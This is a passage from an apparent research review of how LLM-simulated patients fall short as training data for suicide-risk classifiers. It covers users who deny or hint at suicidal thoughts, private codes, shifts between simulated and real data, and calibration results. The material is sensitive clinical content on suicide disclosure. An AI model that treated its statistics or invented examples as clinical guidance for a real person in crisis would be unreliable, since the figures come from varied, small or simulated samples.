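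Safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful content, is a plausible cause with less evidence behind it. Hoang and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that it limits how well models imitate depressed speech. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for answers people like produces cheerful characters. Neither study compared the same model with and without such training. Other results also conflict with the simple explanation that safety training makes models avoid expressing distress. In *The Average Patient*, simulated patients reported more severe symptoms than their labels specified, and the Claude users wrote more negative words than HOPE clients. Safety training could still make it hard for a model to keep expressing distress once someone offers comfort.

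A simulator's design affects how much its patients say, even when the underlying model is the same. With gpt-oss-120b, patients averaged 121 words per message in Patient-Ψ and 319 in Roleplay-doh. Developers sometimes also build the course of the conversation into the simulator. The simulated client in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), built for training volunteers, follows structured conversational phases. A client like this may change in the same way every time because it is instructed to.

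### False signs of risk

None of these studies trained a suicide-risk classifier, but their results show which features could mislead one. A feature becomes a false sign of risk if it is more common in the training messages labelled risky than in those labelled safe. Long messages, for example, don't mislead the classifier if simulated patients at low risk write equally long ones.

The danger is greatest when the risky examples are simulated and the safe ones are real, because any feature that distinguishes simulated text from real text then also predicts the label. BN and colleagues built a model to distinguish real therapy from simulated therapy, and it relied most on the average length of turns and how much that length varied. Together, these two features accounted for 34% of its measured feature importance. A risk classifier trained on simulated risky examples and real safe ones could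 also learn to predict risk from turn length, or from polished grammar, a rich vocabulary and frequent hedging.

Other features could mislead a classifier even if all its training data are simulated. If simulated clients with high-risk personas name their depression openly or use a depressive word in every message, the classifier may come to rely on those words. Some are only weak signs of illness, and others on PSI-Bench's list of depressive words, such as "close", "leave" and "forget", are too common to mean much. The classifier would be especially likely to miss people who hide or only hint at their intentions.

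If simulated patients are in danger early on and hopeful a few turns later, a classifier that sees the whole conversation could also learn to treat a late turn or a hopeful phrase as a sign of safety. A real user may still be stuck at the sixteenth turn, or may reply "ok" between two alarming messages, but the training data would contain few examples of either.

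## Behaviours of people at risk that simulated users leave out

Some people at risk of suicide give a safety classifier little evidence of that risk. They deny thinking about death, hint at it, use words that only they understand, or stop replying. If simulated users never, or almost never, do something that real people do, the training data have a coverage gap. To establish a gap, researchers have to show both that real people behave this way and that simulated users don't. They have shown both for some behaviours, but for others nobody seems to have checked the simulated users.

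### Denying suicidal thoughts

The clinical evidence is strongest for denial of suicidal thoughts. *How Common is Recent Denial of Suicidal Ideation* (Obegi, 2021) reviewed 22 papers and found that about half of people with suicidal thoughts denied them in interviews. About half of those who died by suicide, and about 30% of those who attempted it, had denied such thoughts in the previous week or month. In one study described in Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021), nearly 60% of the people who reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them on the phone less than 24 hours later. Obegi attributes denial to patients' fear of being shamed, accused of seeking attention or sent to hospital.

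McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues pooled 71 studies in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (2019) and estimated that only 41% of people who later died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed. The figure was 46% for psychiatric patients and 22% for everyone else. Follow-up in the cohort studies averaged nine years, so many of the people who expressed no suicidal thoughts may have had none to disclose at the time. Obegi's figures for the last week or month are closer to the situation a chatbot faces.

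Estimates of how many people with suicidal thoughts tell no one vary with who is asked. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* found that 48% of adults with suicidal thoughts had told no one. These people tended to have few social contacts, but also less frequent suicidal thoughts and less severe distress than those who had told someone. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) found a lower figure, about 24% of 1,074 Americans who had ever had suicidal thoughts, perhaps because people have more chances to tell someone over a lifetime. Black and Hispanic participants were less likely to have told someone than White participants.

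Whether a person denies suicidal thoughts sometimes depends on the question. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 332 people said they had never seriously thought about killing themselves. When they then saw a list of specific thoughts, 46 (14%) chose "I should kill myself" or "maybe I should kill myself". Another 38% chose something more passive, such as wishing they were dead. A real user can therefore deny suicidal thoughts in good faith and still be at risk.

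Simulated patients hardly ever deny suicidal thoughts when asked about them. In the interviews for *The Average Patient*, the interviewer said that some people who feel low think they would be better off dead or think of hurting themselves, then asked whether the patient had had such thoughts. When the persona specified at least moderate depression, 95% to 100% of patients disclosed thoughts of being better off dead. Suicidal thoughts are less common among real patients, even in psychiatric emergencies. In *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide*, Hayward, Johnston and colleagues (2025) found them in 76.4% of emergency presentations and 33.4% of non-emergency referrals, though their patients had many different diagnoses.

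Frankness is only part of the explanation. A persona that specifies only the severity of depression leaves the model to fill in whether the patient is suicidal, and it nearly always makes the patient suicidal. The simulated patients therefore include almost no depressed people who truthfully say they are not suicidal, and almost no suicidal people who deny it. The interviews don't show how well a model would simulate a patient who hides suicidal thoughts, because the persona never specified that the patient had any.

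A classifier that reads one message at a time can't detect risk from a denial such as "no, nothing like that", whatever its training data, but one that reads the whole conversation could weigh the denial against other signs. Berman's *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment* examined the records of 157 patients who died by suicide, some of whom had denied suicidal thoughts when last asked. For most of the 157, clinicians had noted earlier suicidal thoughts or attempts, current anxiety or agitation, and sleep problems. But all the patients had died, so the study can't show how well these signs separate people at risk from the many people who are anxious and sleep badly but aren't at risk. A classifier would need examples of denials from both groups to learn the difference.

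### Are people franker with chatbots?

Most of this evidence concerns what people tell clinicians and researchers, but they may tell a chatbot more. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. When asked why they had turned to AI, 62.4% said they didn't want to burden or worry another person, and 21.3% said they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant feared that nobody would look after her husband, who had Alzheimer's, if she went into hospital. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, an interview study of adolescents who self-injure, one participant said of AI, "It's almost easier to open up to, because you know it's not human."

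Users may become less frank if the chatbot starts to act like a crisis service. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked crisis resources and handovers to a human an average of 1.30 places above replies that engaged with the person. The difference fell to 0.54 places among people who had had suicidal thoughts and to 0.07 among those with two or more markers of high risk. Participants were judging an imagined conversation, but their rankings suggest that some of the people most at risk would avoid saying anything that triggers a handover. It is unknown how many suicidal users already hide their thoughts from chatbots.

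### Simulators that hold back

Developers know that simulated patients reveal too much. Mohammadi and colleagues call unprompted oversharing a documented realism problem, and *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the most common problems with patients played by models.

Some simulators already include reluctant patients. One character in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) is Katrina, a depressed 24-year-old who mentions thoughts of self-harm but plays down their seriousness. She hesitates to accept help and opens up gradually if the student shows empathy. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, a chatbot test in which five of the 30 simulated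 users try to minimise their symptoms or risks.

One common technique is to keep the secret from the model that writes the patient's messages. Mohta and colleagues' simulator stores hidden facts and tracks the patient's trust, which rises when the clinician is considerate and falls when they are dismissive. The writing model receives a fact only when trust is high enough and the conversation has met that fact's condition. *Empirically Grounded Behavioral Adaptivity for LLM-Based Virtual Patients in Psychotherapy Training* (2026) uses three levels of disclosure. At the guarded level, a simulated patient called Sam, who is a teacher, can say that work is stressful, that she has nobody to talk to and that things at home feel a bit tense. At the next level, she can also mention fights with her girlfriend. Before each reply, the simulator in *DIPSY* (2026) identifies which item in the patient's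 hidden profile, if any, the doctor's question is about.

These designs stop simulated patients from revealing everything at once, but leaving something out is different from concealing it. People who hide suicidal thoughts know they have them, and may change the subject too quickly or contradict something they said earlier. A model that hasn't been given the secret can't reveal it in these ways, so its guarded messages may lack the clues a classifier would need to learn.

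The alternative is to tell the model everything and instruct it to be guarded, but it may not follow the instruction. Bentley (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, reports a check of an early version of VERA-MH, whose personas specified low, moderate or high disclosure. Clinicians who read the conversations chose the intended level in only 36.5% of 178 ratings, about what chance would produce with three levels. Another 58 ratings were higher than intended and 55 were lower, so the simulated users weren't consistently oversharing.

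### Hints and private codes

Stamatis and colleagues describe a user of the mental health chatbot Ash who had explained a private code to it. Shapes and symbols stood for things such as suicidal thoughts or a self-harm scar, and colours stood for the level of risk. Black meant "intensely thinking of it" and red meant "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in shapes and colours, Ash's safety classifier was not triggered, but the chatbot recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

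Simulated training data was not the cause of this miss, because the classifier was trained on real usage data. No collection of other people's messages, real or simulated, would have contained this user's code. To recognise it, a classifier would need access to the user's earlier explanation and training in how to apply such explanations. Developers could simulate users who define a code and then rely on it.

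Ordinary but ambiguous hints are a more common problem. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports 69 verified messages in real chat logs that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. One was "I don't want to be here anymore", which in another conversation could be about a job or a town. Abbreviations can be unclear too. One of the self-injury cases in which Ash failed to offer crisis resources depended on an ambiguous use of "SH" at the end of the conversation.

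Simulated users tend to name depression openly, which suggests that they hint less often than real users, but nobody seems to have counted hints in matched sets of real and simulated conversations. Developers can write hints themselves, as ROOST did for its handcrafted test of indirect and coded cases, but such a test covers only the hints its writers thought of.

### Risk that develops over weeks

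Many people return to a chatbot repeatedly. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 52% of respondents often or very often used AI as an outlet for ongoing concerns. Signs of danger may then be spread across several conversations, none of which looks alarming on its own.

Anyone judging two real users' conversations with Ash one session at a time would see only part of what happened. One user who talked about self-injury promised to contact another person but received no hotline number until two sessions later. The other received no crisis resources in a conversation about self-harm, but had received them seven days earlier and received them again three days later.

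The main simulators discussed so far don't cover patients who get worse between conversations. PSI-Bench, SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH all simulate single conversations, so no patient returns the following week. Mohta and colleagues' simulated patients remember what they have already said, but this is to keep a single long appointment consistent.

A classifier trained on such data gets no examples of slow deterioration, or of a calm message that is worrying because of what the same person wrote last month. Adding these examples would help only if the product also gives the classifier access to earlier sessions.

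### Leaving, silence and hostility

Workers interviewed for *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention* said that many highly vulnerable people who text crisis services abruptly end the conversation when asked for identifying information. One volunteer said this happens perhaps 75% of the time when staff ask a high-risk texter for a surname or location, but warned that the number was a guess. The workers linked these exits to fear that the service would call the police or an ambulance.

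Simulated users often can't leave when they have had enough. A conversation in SIM-VAIL ends after ten turns, or earlier only if the model playing the user judges that the chatbot has made a relevant safety error. The version of VERA-MH that Bentley describes stopped conversations at 20 turns or 4,000 words and always let the chatbot send the last message. Belli and colleagues' later instruction to stop when the chatbot is no longer useful partly fills this gap.

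Refusing help is better covered. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) uses a script in which the user discloses suicidal thoughts and then turns down crisis referrals up to ten times, with replies such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The script is a good test of whether a chatbot stops offering referrals, but its user is open about being suicidal and keeps talking, whereas a real person might close the app after the first referral.

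When a user stops replying, there is no text to classify. A system could still learn to treat a sudden exit as a warning, for example when someone leaves just after being asked where they are, but only if its training data included conversations that break off at that point.

There is little evidence on hostility in either simulated or real users. Some simulated patients are difficult, such as a character in the same practice tool as Katrina who reacts defensively when the therapist reinforces boundaries. The studies of real users don't report how often people at risk insult a chatbot or accuse it of not caring, so it is unclear how hostile simulated users should be or whether they are hostile enough now.

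### Psychosis, adolescence and second languages

People with psychosis sometimes speak in a disorganised way, jumping between loosely connected ideas or losing track of what they were saying mid-sentence. SIM-VAIL's personas for psychosis centre on threat perception and aberrant salience, the sense that ordinary things have special significance. A model can portray both without disorganised speech.

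Clinicians gave SIM-VAIL's exchanges an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and called only 1% clearly artificial. But the exchanges covered simulated users with five different conditions, so a high average doesn't show that disorganised speech occurs as often as it should. If disorganised speech is missing from the training data, a classifier may fail to recognise a threat or a plan in a message that is hard to follow.

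Adolescents write differently from adults and confide in different people. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, researchers who imitate adolescents use indirect, ambiguous language and a relaxed tone, and reveal information gradually. In one scenario, they played a teenage girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity". A classifier trained on adults' explicit statements could easily mistake this for fantasy.

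*Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) notes that young people who disclose suicidal thoughts prefer to tell friends and family, not mental health professionals. *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors* (Brausch, Kalgren and Howd, 2024) found that 75% of 100 adolescent inpatients had told someone about suicidal thoughts. The figure for adolescents in general may be lower, since telling someone can lead to being admitted. None of the comparisons of simulated and real conversations described so far looked at adolescents separately, so how well models imitate them is untested.

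Even less evidence exists on people writing in a second language. They may translate an idiom literally or switch languages when upset, and a classifier that relies on familiar phrases could miss the meaning. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed only adults fluent in English, so their survey doesn't cover these users. Mohta and colleagues describe a patient simulator by Kyung and colleagues with settings for language proficiency, recall of medical history and confusion. Developers can therefore ask for a less fluent patient, but the setting alone is not evidence that the simulated patient writes like, say, a Vietnamese speaker in distress.

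### How behaviour disappears during production

Personas affect what simulated patients disclose. *The Average Patient* found that personas from TalkDep, another published simulator, made suicidal thoughts less common on the PHQ-9, as the CACTUS descriptions did. Rates with the TalkDep personas ranged from 32% to 72%, depending on the model. These personas give each patient four key symptoms, a life history and a communication style. A model tends to have the patient say what the persona mentions, so a behaviour that is hard to write as a fact about the patient, such as evading a question, can easily get lost.

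Models may also soften distress, but the evidence for this is weaker. In Bentley's study, clinicians' ratings of suicide risk matched the persona's intended level in 71.6% of 208 cases, and 53 of the 59 mismatches were lower than intended. Because the clinicians judged risk only from the conversation, the low ratings could equally mean that the models understated the risk or that some simulated users hid it well. In *The Average Patient*, by contrast, most models portrayed patients as more ill than their labels specified. Models rarely refused to play their role in Bentley's study, doing so in only one of 90 conversations.

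Content filters have a clearer effect, because they delete text. The cloud platform that ran Llama 3.3 for *The Average Patient* removed the model's answer to the question about suicidal thoughts in 78.8% of the interviews with severity personas. When the researchers tested the filter, it also blocked explicit denials. All four times they tried it, the filter blocked a patient's statement that they had never had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Denials that didn't name the subject got through every time. *The Average Patient* therefore reports nothing about suicidal thoughts in Llama's patients.

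A developer who didn't notice the filter would lose both admissions and clear denials, and keep mostly vague answers. The filter removed none of the other six models' answers, so filters can affect some models more than others. Losses can also depend on how severe a persona's condition is. On the eating disorder questionnaire, the platform blocked 53 to 58 of 450 prompts for each OpenAI model, and up to about 20% of the prompts for the more severe personas. Before the researchers added this and other questionnaires, the platform had blocked only 0.27% of prompts.

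### Which gaps are established

The table distinguishes between behaviours that at least some simulators leave out and behaviours that nobody has measured. A behaviour missing from one simulator may be present in another.

| Behaviour | What is known about simulated users | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Saying no when asked about suicidal thoughts | At most 5% of patients did so when the persona named at least moderate depression | Shown to be nearly absent with severity personas |
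| Holding back or playing down risk | Several simulators include it, but VERA-MH's users did not reliably follow their disclosure levels | Present, but hard to control |
| Risk that develops across sessions | PSI-Bench, SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH simulate single conversations | Missing by design |
| Leaving because the user has had enough | Missing from SIM-VAIL; Belli and colleagues have added a form of it to VERA-MH | Missing from some simulators |
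| Refusing referrals | Available in scripted tests | Present |
| Hints and private codes | No comparison with real users | Untested |
| Hostility | Some defensive characters exist, but real rates are unknown | Untested |
| Disorganised speech | Personas for psychosis describe beliefs and perceptions | Untested |
| Adolescents' ways of writing | Researchers have imitated them, but model-played adolescents lack a direct comparison | Untested |
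| Writing in a second language | One simulator has a proficiency setting | Untested |

Real data can also miss behaviours, especially when the sample is small. The random sample of Ash conversations contained only six with suicidal thoughts or self-injury, too few to include every behaviour in the table. Simulation can produce many examples of rare cases. Weilnhammer and colleagues generated 162 conversations with simulated users who had psychosis and 162 with simulated users who had mania. A developer who knows that people at risk deny it, or leave when asked where they live, can generate as many examples of these behaviours as needed, but would still have to check against real conversations that the examples are realistic.

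## How simulated training data cause classifier errors

Unrealistic training data do not always make a classifier worse. If simulated patients never swear, a classifier trained on their messages may still recognise a suicide plan that contains a swear word. Whether a flaw causes errors depends on how it makes the simulated data differ from real data. The two can differ in their inputs, in how common risk is, in what a given message implies and in which cases they cover. Developers can correct for only some of these differences afterwards.

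### Inputs, prevalence, meaning and coverage

A classifier estimates p(*y* | *x*), the probability that *y* is the correct label for a message *x*, where *y* is either risk or no risk.

Simulated users may write some kinds of message, such as long, polished ones, more often than real users do, although a given message implies the same risk whoever writes it. The distribution of messages, p(*x*), differs, but the distribution of risk given a message, p(*y* | *x*), does not. This is called covariate shift (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023, *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*). Covariate shift does little harm if the training data also contain plenty of short, clumsy messages with correct labels. It does more harm when such messages are scarce, or when the classifier is too simple to fit every kind of message well and so fits the kinds that simulated users write most.

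A difference in prevalence means that risk is more common in one dataset than in the other, as it was in MindGuard's simulated training data compared with its test set. If the risky and safe messages are otherwise realistic, the classifier still ranks messages correctly, but its probabilities are too high. A developer who knows the real prevalence can correct them:

real odds = odds from the classifier × (overall odds of risk in real data / overall odds of risk in simulated data)

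Suppose half of the training messages were risky and the classifier gives a message a 95% probability of risk, which is odds of 19 to 1. If only 1% of real messages are risky, the overall odds of risk are 1 to 99, and the corrected odds for this message are 19 to 99, or a probability of about 16%.

The same message can also imply a different level of risk in the two datasets for reasons other than prevalence. This is usually called concept shift. In *The Average Patient*, nearly every simulated patient with at least moderate depression disclosed suicidal thoughts, so a message about sleepless nights and worthlessness would imply suicidal thoughts more strongly there than in real life. Labelling can have the same effect. A developer might label everything a "high-risk" persona writes as risky, even a remark about a late bus. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided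 Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) treat the labels that come with generated examples as weak for this kind of reason and consider cleaning them essential.

A coverage gap is the extreme case of covariate shift. The classifier still scores messages of the missing kind, but it has to extrapolate from other messages.

### Why weighting cannot fill a gap

The usual correction for covariate shift is importance weighting, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. During training, each simulated message counts in proportion to how much more common it is among real users:

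w(*x*) = p_real(*x*) / p_sim(*x*)

If hints make up 20% of real messages and 5% of simulated ones, each simulated hint gets a weight of 4. The other messages make up 80% of the real data and 95% of the simulated data, so each simulated one gets a weight of about 0.84.

This works because training minimises the average of some error L(*x*), and the weights turn an average over simulated messages into an average over real ones:

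Σ p_real(*x*) L(*x*) = Σ p_sim(*x*) w(*x*) L(*x*)

The two sides are equal only if every message that real users write has some chance of appearing in the simulation. Where p_sim(*x*) is zero, the weight is undefined and there is no simulated message to apply it to, so the right-hand side omits those messages. If they make up 10% of real messages, the classifier trains as if that 10% did not exist, however accurate the other weights are. The true weights would then average 0.9 over the simulated data instead of 1, but developers who rescale their weights to average 1 would not see this sign that messages are missing.

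Weighting also works badly when a behaviour is merely very rare in the simulation. Suppose 40% of real risky conversations are indirect, but only ten of a developer's 10,000 simulated ones are. Each of those ten gets a weight of 400, and together they count for as much as 4,000 conversations. If three of them happen to mention a bridge, the classifier may learn that bridges are a sign of risk. A standard measure of the damage is the effective sample size:

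effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In this example, the 10,000 weighted conversations are about as informative as 62 unweighted ones. Segovia-Martín and colleagues warn that weighting can perform poorly when there are gaps or large weights. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) describes simulations in which ignoring the difference between the datasets gave better results than correcting for it, even when the correction used the true weights.

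Developers do not know the true weights for text and must estimate them, for example by training a second classifier to distinguish real messages from simulated ones and using its odds as weights. The easier the two are to tell apart, the more extreme the weights become, and features as simple as turn length helped BN and colleagues' classifier distinguish real therapy from simulated therapy. Estimating the weights also requires a sample of real conversations, which developers were already short of. Weighting does not correct concept shift, because it changes how much each example counts but not its label.

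### An invented example

Suppose a classifier has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity on a test in which half of the simulated conversations show risk. The developer then runs it on 100,000 real conversations, of which 1% show risk, about the rate that clinicians in Stamatis and colleagues' study found in conversations with Ash.

If the classifier performs as well as it did on the test, it catches 950 of the 1,000 real cases and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 4,950 (5%) of the 99,000 harmless conversations. Only 950 of its 5,900 flags are therefore correct, a positive predictive value of about 16%, compared with 95% on the balanced test.

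Now suppose that 40% of the real cases are indirect, that the simulated data contained none like them, and that the classifier catches only half of them. It catches 570 of the 600 direct cases and 200 of the 400 indirect ones.

| | Prevalence differs | Prevalence differs and indirect cases are missing from the simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases caught | 950 | 770 |
| Real cases missed | 50 | 230 |
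| False alarms | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 77% |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 13% |

The number of missed cases more than quadruples. For other assumptions, with *g* as the share of real cases in the gap, the relation is:

sensitivity = (1 − *g*) × sensitivity to covered cases + *g* × sensitivity to cases in the gap

If only 10% of the cases were indirect, sensitivity would be 90.5% and the classifier would miss 95 people.

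The developer could have predicted the low positive predictive value before launch, because it follows from the test results and the prevalence. The fall in sensitivity does not show up in the test, because the simulated users there, like those in the training data, never hint. After launch, staff who review the flags will soon find that five out of six are wrong, but they will find the missed cases only if someone reads conversations the classifier did not flag.

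Simulated data can also lack some kinds of harmless conversations. Real users quote song lyrics, grieve for dead parents and say that their homework is killing them. If wrongly flagging these conversations lowered the classifier's specificity from 95% to 90%, the number of false alarms would double to 9,900, and only 7% of the flags would be correct.

Changing the dataset can have a larger effect than this. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) tested a crisis filter on two sets of messages, one from Verily and one from NVIDIA. Sensitivity was similar, at 99.0% on Verily's messages and 98.2% on NVIDIA's, but specificity fell from 99.2% to 85.9%. If 1% of messages showed a crisis, about 56% of the filter's flags would be correct at the Verily rates and about 7% at the NVIDIA rates. Specificity fell even though the two datasets shared six of their ten most frequent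 words. Part of the drop may reflect disagreement about what counts as a crisis rather than errors by the filter.

Tests that consist mostly of crises are particularly poor at measuring false alarms. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a crisis detector on 40 Reddit posts, of which only ten showed no crisis. The detector labelled all ten correctly, but with so few posts its true false alarm rate could be as high as 31% (the upper end of the 95% confidence interval). The paper also reports that 77% of the posts labelled "no crisis" belonged there, which means that the detector gave 13 posts this label and missed three of the 30 crises. The paper wrongly describes this result as a slight tendency towards false alarms, which it considers a desirable bias.

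### Predicting suicidal thoughts from a questionnaire

*The Average Patient* reports an experiment on how simulated training data affect a classifier's predictions about real people. The classifier, a simple logistic regression model, weighs a person's answers to the first eight PHQ-9 items to estimate the probability that they report any thoughts of death or self-harm on the ninth.

The researchers trained one classifier on each of the 17 language models' questionnaires, about 450 per model, and one on all 17 sets together. They trained another on 19,685 real people from the NHANES health survey between 2005 and 2012. They tested the classifiers on 5,747 participants from 2013 to 2023 who scored at least 5 on the first eight items. In the combined simulated training set, 55.5% of patients reported thoughts of death or self-harm, compared with 3.2% of the real people in the NHANES training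 set.

The classifiers trained on simulated patients were badly calibrated, as measured by the calibration slope, which compares differences in predicted log odds with differences in actual outcomes. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. The classifier trained on real people had a slope of 0.83, and those trained on simulated patients had slopes of 0.17 to 0.27. At a slope of 0.25, if the classifier gives one person 16 times the odds of another, the true odds are only twice as high.

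The relationship between the other symptoms and suicidal thoughts must have been different in the simulated patients, because neither prevalence alone nor the smaller training sets can explain these slopes. A difference in prevalence moves everyone's log odds by the same amount, which leaves the slope unchanged. The slope was still 0.25 with the larger, combined set of 7,582 simulated patients.

The next table compares the predictions with the test group's answers. The last column is for the classifier trained on all the simulated patients together.

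| Total on the first eight items | People | Reported thoughts of death or self-harm | Predicted after training on real people | Predicted after training on simulated patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 3,704 | 6.3% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 10–14 | 1,319 | 17.7% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| 15–19 | 550 | 38.5% | 39.7% | 73.3% |
| 20–24 | 174 | 57.5% | 68.6% | 99.1% |

The errors at the top of the table are less striking than those at the bottom but may matter more. About 233 people with totals from 5 to 9 reported these thoughts, 30% of everyone in the test group who did. The classifier trained on simulated patients predicted about 15. A service that offered help only to people with a high predicted risk would miss nearly all of them.

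The classifiers were much better at ranking people. AUC was between 0.72 and 0.81 after training on simulated patients, and between 0.76 and 0.78 after training on equally large random samples of real people. This comparison favors the simulated patients, because a random sample of 450 real people includes only about 14 with suicidal thoughts.

So the researchers also drew training sets of real people whose totals on the first eight items matched those of the simulated patients. These sets gave AUCs of 0.80 to 0.81. The simulated sets did worse for 16 of the 17 models, but the difference was significant for only five. When the researchers combined the models, the loss in AUC was 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.015 to 0.040).

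They then looked for the cause by choosing real people who also matched the simulated patients on the ninth item, which measures suicidal thoughts. The loss disappeared, so it had come from concept shift, a difference in how often patients with a given total reported suicidal thoughts. Simulated patients reported them 55% of the time, compared with 31% for real people with the same totals. The simulated patients' lack of variety did not detectably harm the ranking, although it might in a task where the total is less informative.

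Artificial data do not have to cause such errors. The researchers also created artificial respondents with a statistical model fitted to real people's answers, and a classifier trained on their data had a slope of 0.81 and an AUC of 0.79.

### What real data restored

The researchers then recalibrated the classifiers using data from 1,000 real people who were in neither the training sets nor the test group. Recalibration fits two numbers, one that multiplies every predicted log odds and one that is added to the result. The researchers judged the recalibrated classifiers by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the person had the thoughts and 0 if not). Lower scores are better.

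Before recalibration, the classifiers trained on simulated patients had Brier scores of 0.114 to 0.240. Giving everyone the test group's average probability, 13.5%, would have scored about 0.117, better than 16 of the 17 classifiers. After recalibration, the classifiers scored 0.097 to 0.106, close to the 0.098 to 0.100 of classifiers trained on real data with the same totals. Recalibration did not affect AUC because it never changes the order in which a classifier ranks people.

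This result is encouraging, but it depends on having 1,000 real people with known answers, and a developer with that many could train a classifier on them directly. A random sample of 1,000 chat conversations would also be less useful, because at a prevalence of 1% it would contain about ten real cases, too few to fit the correction reliably.

Adding simulated patients to a small set of real people improved the classifier's ranking but made its probabilities less accurate. With 100 real people, AUC rose from 0.743 to about 0.78, but the Brier score got worse by 0.005 to 0.008. With 500 real people, AUC rose by only about 0.02, and the Brier score got worse by 0.009 to 0.015. The probabilities became less accurate as the researchers added more simulated patients to the 500 real people. A developer might accept this trade if the classifier is only used to decide which conversations staff should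 read first, but should not if the probability itself is used, for example to trigger an emergency response above 50%.

The experiment used questionnaires rather than chat. The classifier used eight numbers to predict an answer on a form, not a suicide attempt. A text classifier usually starts from a language model already trained on a large amount of human writing, which could protect it from some of these errors. But text also contains many more features that can become false signs of risk.

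### Training on generated text and testing on real text

Studies that train text classifiers on synthetic data often test them on synthetic data too. *High-accuracy prediction of mental health scores from English BERT embeddings*, for example, used no real patient data and describes performance on real self-reports as future work. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey with its own case studies, identifies only one study whose reported score comes from real communication.

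The better design goes back at least to 2020. That year, Ive and colleagues trained a language model on UK mental health records and tested whether classifiers trained on its output worked on real records, according to *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026). *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025) describes a later experiment with ten tasks, in which synthetic data were nearly as good as real data where the correct label was clear, and considerably worse where it was a matter of judgement. Assessing suicide risk often takes judgement, particularly when people only hint at it.

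#### Bullying chats

In *Synthetic vs. Gold* (2025), Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, to detect cyberbullying. BERT classified authentic chats with 75.8% accuracy after training on synthetic chats, compared with 81.5% after training on authentic ones.

A third version of the classifier allows a rough estimate of where the loss came from. Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues trained it on authentic chats labelled by a language model, and it scored 79.1%. Replacing human labels with a model's labels therefore lowered the score by 2.4 percentage points. The remaining 3.3 points presumably came from the synthetic messages themselves, if the model labelled synthetic chats about as well as authentic ones.

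The "authentic" chats were also simulated, by teenagers who played bullies, victims and their supporters. The study therefore compared language models with human role-players, and does not show how either version would perform on real bullying.

Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, looked at how model-written chats differ from the teenagers' role-plays. They compared ten role-played conversations with 40 from each of three models, GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3. All three reproduced the general structure, in which bullies accuse and give orders more often than victims do. But they distorted smaller patterns that a classifier could pick up:

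| Share of messages | Teenagers | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullies' messages with humour | 13.3% | 10.7% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| Victim supporters' messages with humour | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Victim supporters' messages with an apology or defence | 24.7% | 71.0% | 99.1% | 80.7% |

In the synthetic chats, almost nobody on the victim's side joked, so a classifier could learn to treat joking as a sign of bullying. It could also learn that defensive messages are almost always harmless. Both would be cases of concept shift. Ten role-played conversations are a small basis for these percentages, and a language model labeled which messages were humorous. Still, the gap in defensive messages is so large that sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

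GPT-4o tended to tone down harmful content, while Grok-2 exaggerated aggression. Two developers using the same scenarios and roles but different models could therefore end up with classifiers that make different mistakes.

#### Answers from a suicide-screening interview

The closest study to suicide-risk classification, *Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes* (Villagomez-Garcia, Martínez-Miranda and Rodríguez-González, 2026), used only 374 real records of patients' short answers at a first interview. Just 11 of the patients showed no suicidal behaviour, because the screening platform mostly received people who had already come to clinicians' attention. GPT-4o generated about 7,000 more records from a target diagnosis and one example of each category.

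The researchers reported macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 score for suicidal patients and the F1 score for the others, so the 11 suicidal patients count as much as the other 363. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The table shows the scores on real records from the team's preliminary comparison.

| Classifier | Real data only | Real and synthetic | Synthetic only |
|---|---|---|---|
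| Random forest | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
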